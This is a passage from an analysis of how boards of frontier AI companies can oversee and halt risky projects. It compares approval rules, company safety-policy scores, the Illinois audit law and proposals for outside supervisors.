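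Suppose 100 projects each have a serious problem, and directors would notice 30 of them unaided. Under a "continue unless stopped" rule, the directors can order a halt to at most 30 projects. If staff carry out only two-thirds of those orders, at most 20 projects stop. The other 70 continue if nobody mentions their problems, so the executive doesn't need to mislead anyone about them.

Under "stop unless approved", the executive must bring evidence for all 100 projects. If full evidence would let directors recognise 80 of the problems, they could halt 80 projects without knowing any more about AI than before. Staff would also find the rule easier to follow, because they would only have to wait for a vote. Under a halt order, they would have to shut down work that their boss wants to continue.

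Selective evidence reduces this advantage. Suppose the executive leaves out the decisive test result in a share s of cases, and directors in those cases notice only what they would have noticed unaided. They then halt 80(1 − s) + 30s projects. They could halt even fewer if a reassuring presentation makes them less watchful and they notice only 10% of the problems it conceals.

| How often the executive leaves out the decisive evidence | Projects halted if directors stay watchful | Projects halted if the presentation reassures them |
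|---|---|---|
| Never | 80 | 80 |
| Half the time | 55 | 45 |
| Always | 30 | 10 |

In this example, "stop unless approved" never does worse than the alternative if the directors stay watchful, but it does worse if the presentation reassures them and the executive leaves out the decisive evidence in more than about 71% of cases. These figures are invented, but they suggest that an approval rule is only worth having if directors have some control over what goes into the file.

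The best protection is to agree on what the file must contain before anyone knows the results. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to medicine, where researchers write down before a trial what would count as success. If the committee has agreed to a list of five tests and the executive presents four, any director can see that one is missing. An executive could still design five easy tests, so someone who does not answer to the executive should help choose them. Internal auditors could also compare the file with the raw logs.

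Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something close to "stop unless approved". Each company would publish in advance the work it must complete before the next major step. This could include certain evaluations or the review of a serious incident. They worry about "review debt", which builds up when a company trains a new model before it has resolved the problems found in the last one. They also admit that such a rule leaves room for discretion, because somebody still has to define the conditions and decide whether the company has met them.

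Approval at the start of a training run cannot deal with a danger that appears halfway through, so one answer is for approvals to expire. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest giving each AI agent a named owner, a stated purpose and a date on which it stops unless renewed. A board could likewise approve a training run for 30 days at a time. The person who manages the computing cluster would need a current approval code to keep the run going, and the directors would get a monthly list of everything the cluster ran. An executive might still hide a run under another project's name, but would need help from staff who knew the board would see the list.

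The written policies are much weaker than this. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the twelve companies had reasonably clear procedures for deciding whether to go ahead. But no company scored above 50% for a commitment to halt development if its safeguards proved inadequate, and eight scored 25% or less. Four reached 50%, including xAI, which said only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. Anthropic, another of the four, was scored on the May 2025 version of its policy, before it dropped its pledge to pause.

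### Keeping the directors in office

Staggered terms are the simplest protection against shareholders. If three of nine seats come up for election each year, a shareholder with most of the votes has to win two annual elections to replace a majority of the board. This takes between one and two years, longer than most training runs. A company could also protect its safety committee members by allowing their removal only by a large majority of the board, and by telling the state attorney general before the vote.

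Rules on removal would have done little to help OpenAI's directors in 2023, because they gave way to pressure from staff, investors and Microsoft. A board can prepare for such pressure by keeping its own lawyer and technical adviser, with a yearly budget that executives cannot cut. An executive could still deny the advisers access to records, so the board's resolution should give the advisers the same right to records as the directors.

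Staff equity is harder to fix. In 2023 OpenAI's employees stood to lose a share sale if Altman did not return, and a halt that lowered the company's value would put employees in a similar position. The company could promise in advance to buy some of their shares at the pre-halt price. Suppose an employee owns shares worth $1 million and a halt halves their value. If the company buys 40% of the shares at the old price, the employee loses $300,000 instead of $500,000.

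This would be expensive. If the staff owned $10 billion of shares, the company would need $4 billion in cash, just as the halt was reducing its income. It would have to set the money aside beforehand, and many companies would rather spend it on computers. A cheaper version would fix the dates of share sales in advance and stop managers from cancelling a sale because of a halt, but an outside buyer could still withdraw.

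The evidence for changing staff equity is indirect, because nobody knows how many of OpenAI's employees would have signed the 2023 letter without the share sale. A rival could also outbid the guarantee, as Microsoft's offer to hire everyone showed. The measure would probably help most with employees who already partly agree with the directors but cannot afford to say so.

### How the published policies score

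Stelling and colleagues give the most detailed account of AI companies' governance promises. They scored each policy from 0% to 100% on every criterion and weighted the criteria by importance, with governance making up a quarter of the total. One researcher scored the governance criteria and two others reviewed the results. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

The median governance score was 20%. Anthropic scored highest at 49% and Cohere lowest at 7%. The table shows how seven companies scored on the points that matter most to a board.

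| Company | Reports to senior managers and the board | Board-level risk committee | Challenge to management | Internal audit | Executive risk officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 90% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| G42 | 50% | 10% or less | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Amazon | 50% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 90% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% |
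| xAI | 0% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 0% | 25% |

The column on reports combines reports to managers with reports to directors, so a company can score well even if its directors hear nothing. Amazon earned its 50% for telling a senior vice president, the chief security officer and the lawyers when a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI's reports go to its staff advisory group. Anthropic's policy was clearer, because it named the board and the trust among the recipients.

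OpenAI's 90% score for its board committee is based on the committee's formal powers, whether or not it uses them. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the policy of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third overall.

A company that combined the best governance commitments already in these policies would score 75%, nearly four times the median. The gap was larger for governance than for any other part of the study. An AI company can't easily argue that a board committee or a risk officer is impractical when a competitor already has one.

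### Audits and supervisors from outside

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. California nearly required them first. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version of SB 53 with yearly audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left the audits out.

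The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires yearly audits of large developers from 2028. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework, and must assess whether the senior staff in charge have enough power to do their work. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

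The assessment of senior staff is the most useful part for a board. An auditor who found that the safety lead could not see the training logs, or could not delay a run, would have to consider whether that person had any real power. But the section on audits does not require the auditor to brief the directors. The directors could easily arrange this by meeting the auditor without the executives and reading the full report before the company redacts it.

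An executive can fairly easily weaken the audit by writing a framework that promises little and is therefore easy to comply with, or by choosing an auditor who wants to be hired again next year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, violating the law can bring penalties of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Even for the smallest company the law treats as large, $3 million is at most 0.6% of yearly revenue.

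On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and a company that dislikes the auditor's conclusions can leave without a legal penalty. It could matter at a company whose board had no safety committee, but OpenAI and Anthropic already had one. For them, its value depends on whether the committee can stop a training run and whether the auditor reports to the committee.

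Rosenbacke and colleagues propose placing a team of outsiders inside each company, with the same access as employees and the authority to halt the three actions on their list. All the companies would pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so no company would pay its own supervisors. A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. OpenAI's embedded assessors, by contrast, can publish findings but have no reported power to halt anything.

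For a board, the time limits may be the best part of this plan. An executive could withhold a warning only until the deadline, when it would go to the directors automatically. The directors would also know that an outside body would hear of it if they did nothing.

No AI company has accepted such a supervisor, so the evidence comes from banking. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks let their clearing house examine members and suspend or expel those that did not pass, which is an encouraging precedent for supervision by contract. A less encouraging precedent is Switzerland's financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

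The plan's weakest point is that a company can leave. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a laboratory facing an expensive stop might withdraw from the contract, restructure itself or move the work to another country, and they think a lasting system will need legislation. Three of them disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may have a commercial interest in companies keeping more records. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but the argument for a supervisor who can stop a project does not depend on their products.

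### Expertise, leaks, delay and mistaken halts

Critics of stronger boards fairly object that most directors do not understand frontier AI. A board that cannot follow the evidence may approve everything, or refuse everything until somebody reassures it. But many useful checks need little technical knowledge, such as confirming that the monitor was on or that all five agreed tests are in the file. For the rest, the committee needs at least one member like Christiano and an adviser the board pays. Even expert directors will sometimes approve a dangerous model.

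Leaks are easier to manage. If 300 employees already know about a project, telling five directors adds less than 2% to the number of people who could reveal it. Directors with ties to a competitor should stay out of the discussion. The Illinois law lets companies restrict auditors' note-taking and copying and make them read sensitive material on site. Directors could accept the same conditions. Publishing the details of a halt is riskier because somebody could exploit a weakness they may describe. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish the existence and outcome of a decision but keep the evidence private.

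The strongest practical objection to "stop unless approved" is delay. Suppose ten of 100 requests for approval hide a serious problem. With full evidence, directors would halt eight of the ten, compared with three under "continue unless stopped". Suppose also that each request takes two days to review, and that directors mistakenly refuse nine of the 90 safe projects, delaying each by 30 days. The total delay is 470 days, or 94 days for each of the five extra problems halted.

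A three-month delay is worth accepting to prevent an attack on another company, but not to catch a bug that engineers would have fixed in a week. This comparison supports approval rules for a few dangerous steps, but not for ordinary research. It also leaves out competitors, who may carry on during the delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues would bring their outside stops into force only once a set number of companies had signed up. This is fairer to the first company to sign, but no company would be bound until then.

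Directors may also halt a project by mistake, or because they fear blame, since a refusal is easier to defend than an approval that ends in disaster. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to surgeons who keep their death rates low by turning away the sickest patients. Even if the result was bad, these researchers would judge decision-makers on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing. A board could hold itself to the same standard by recording its reasons for every refusal as well as every approval.

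Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose a short emergency stop and a quick right of appeal. A board could let its safety lead halt a project for 72 hours, after which work would resume unless the committee voted to extend the stop. This would limit the harm from a false alarm, but an executive could withhold the evidence until the 72 hours ran out. To prevent that, the stop should continue automatically until the committee has received the evidence it asked for.
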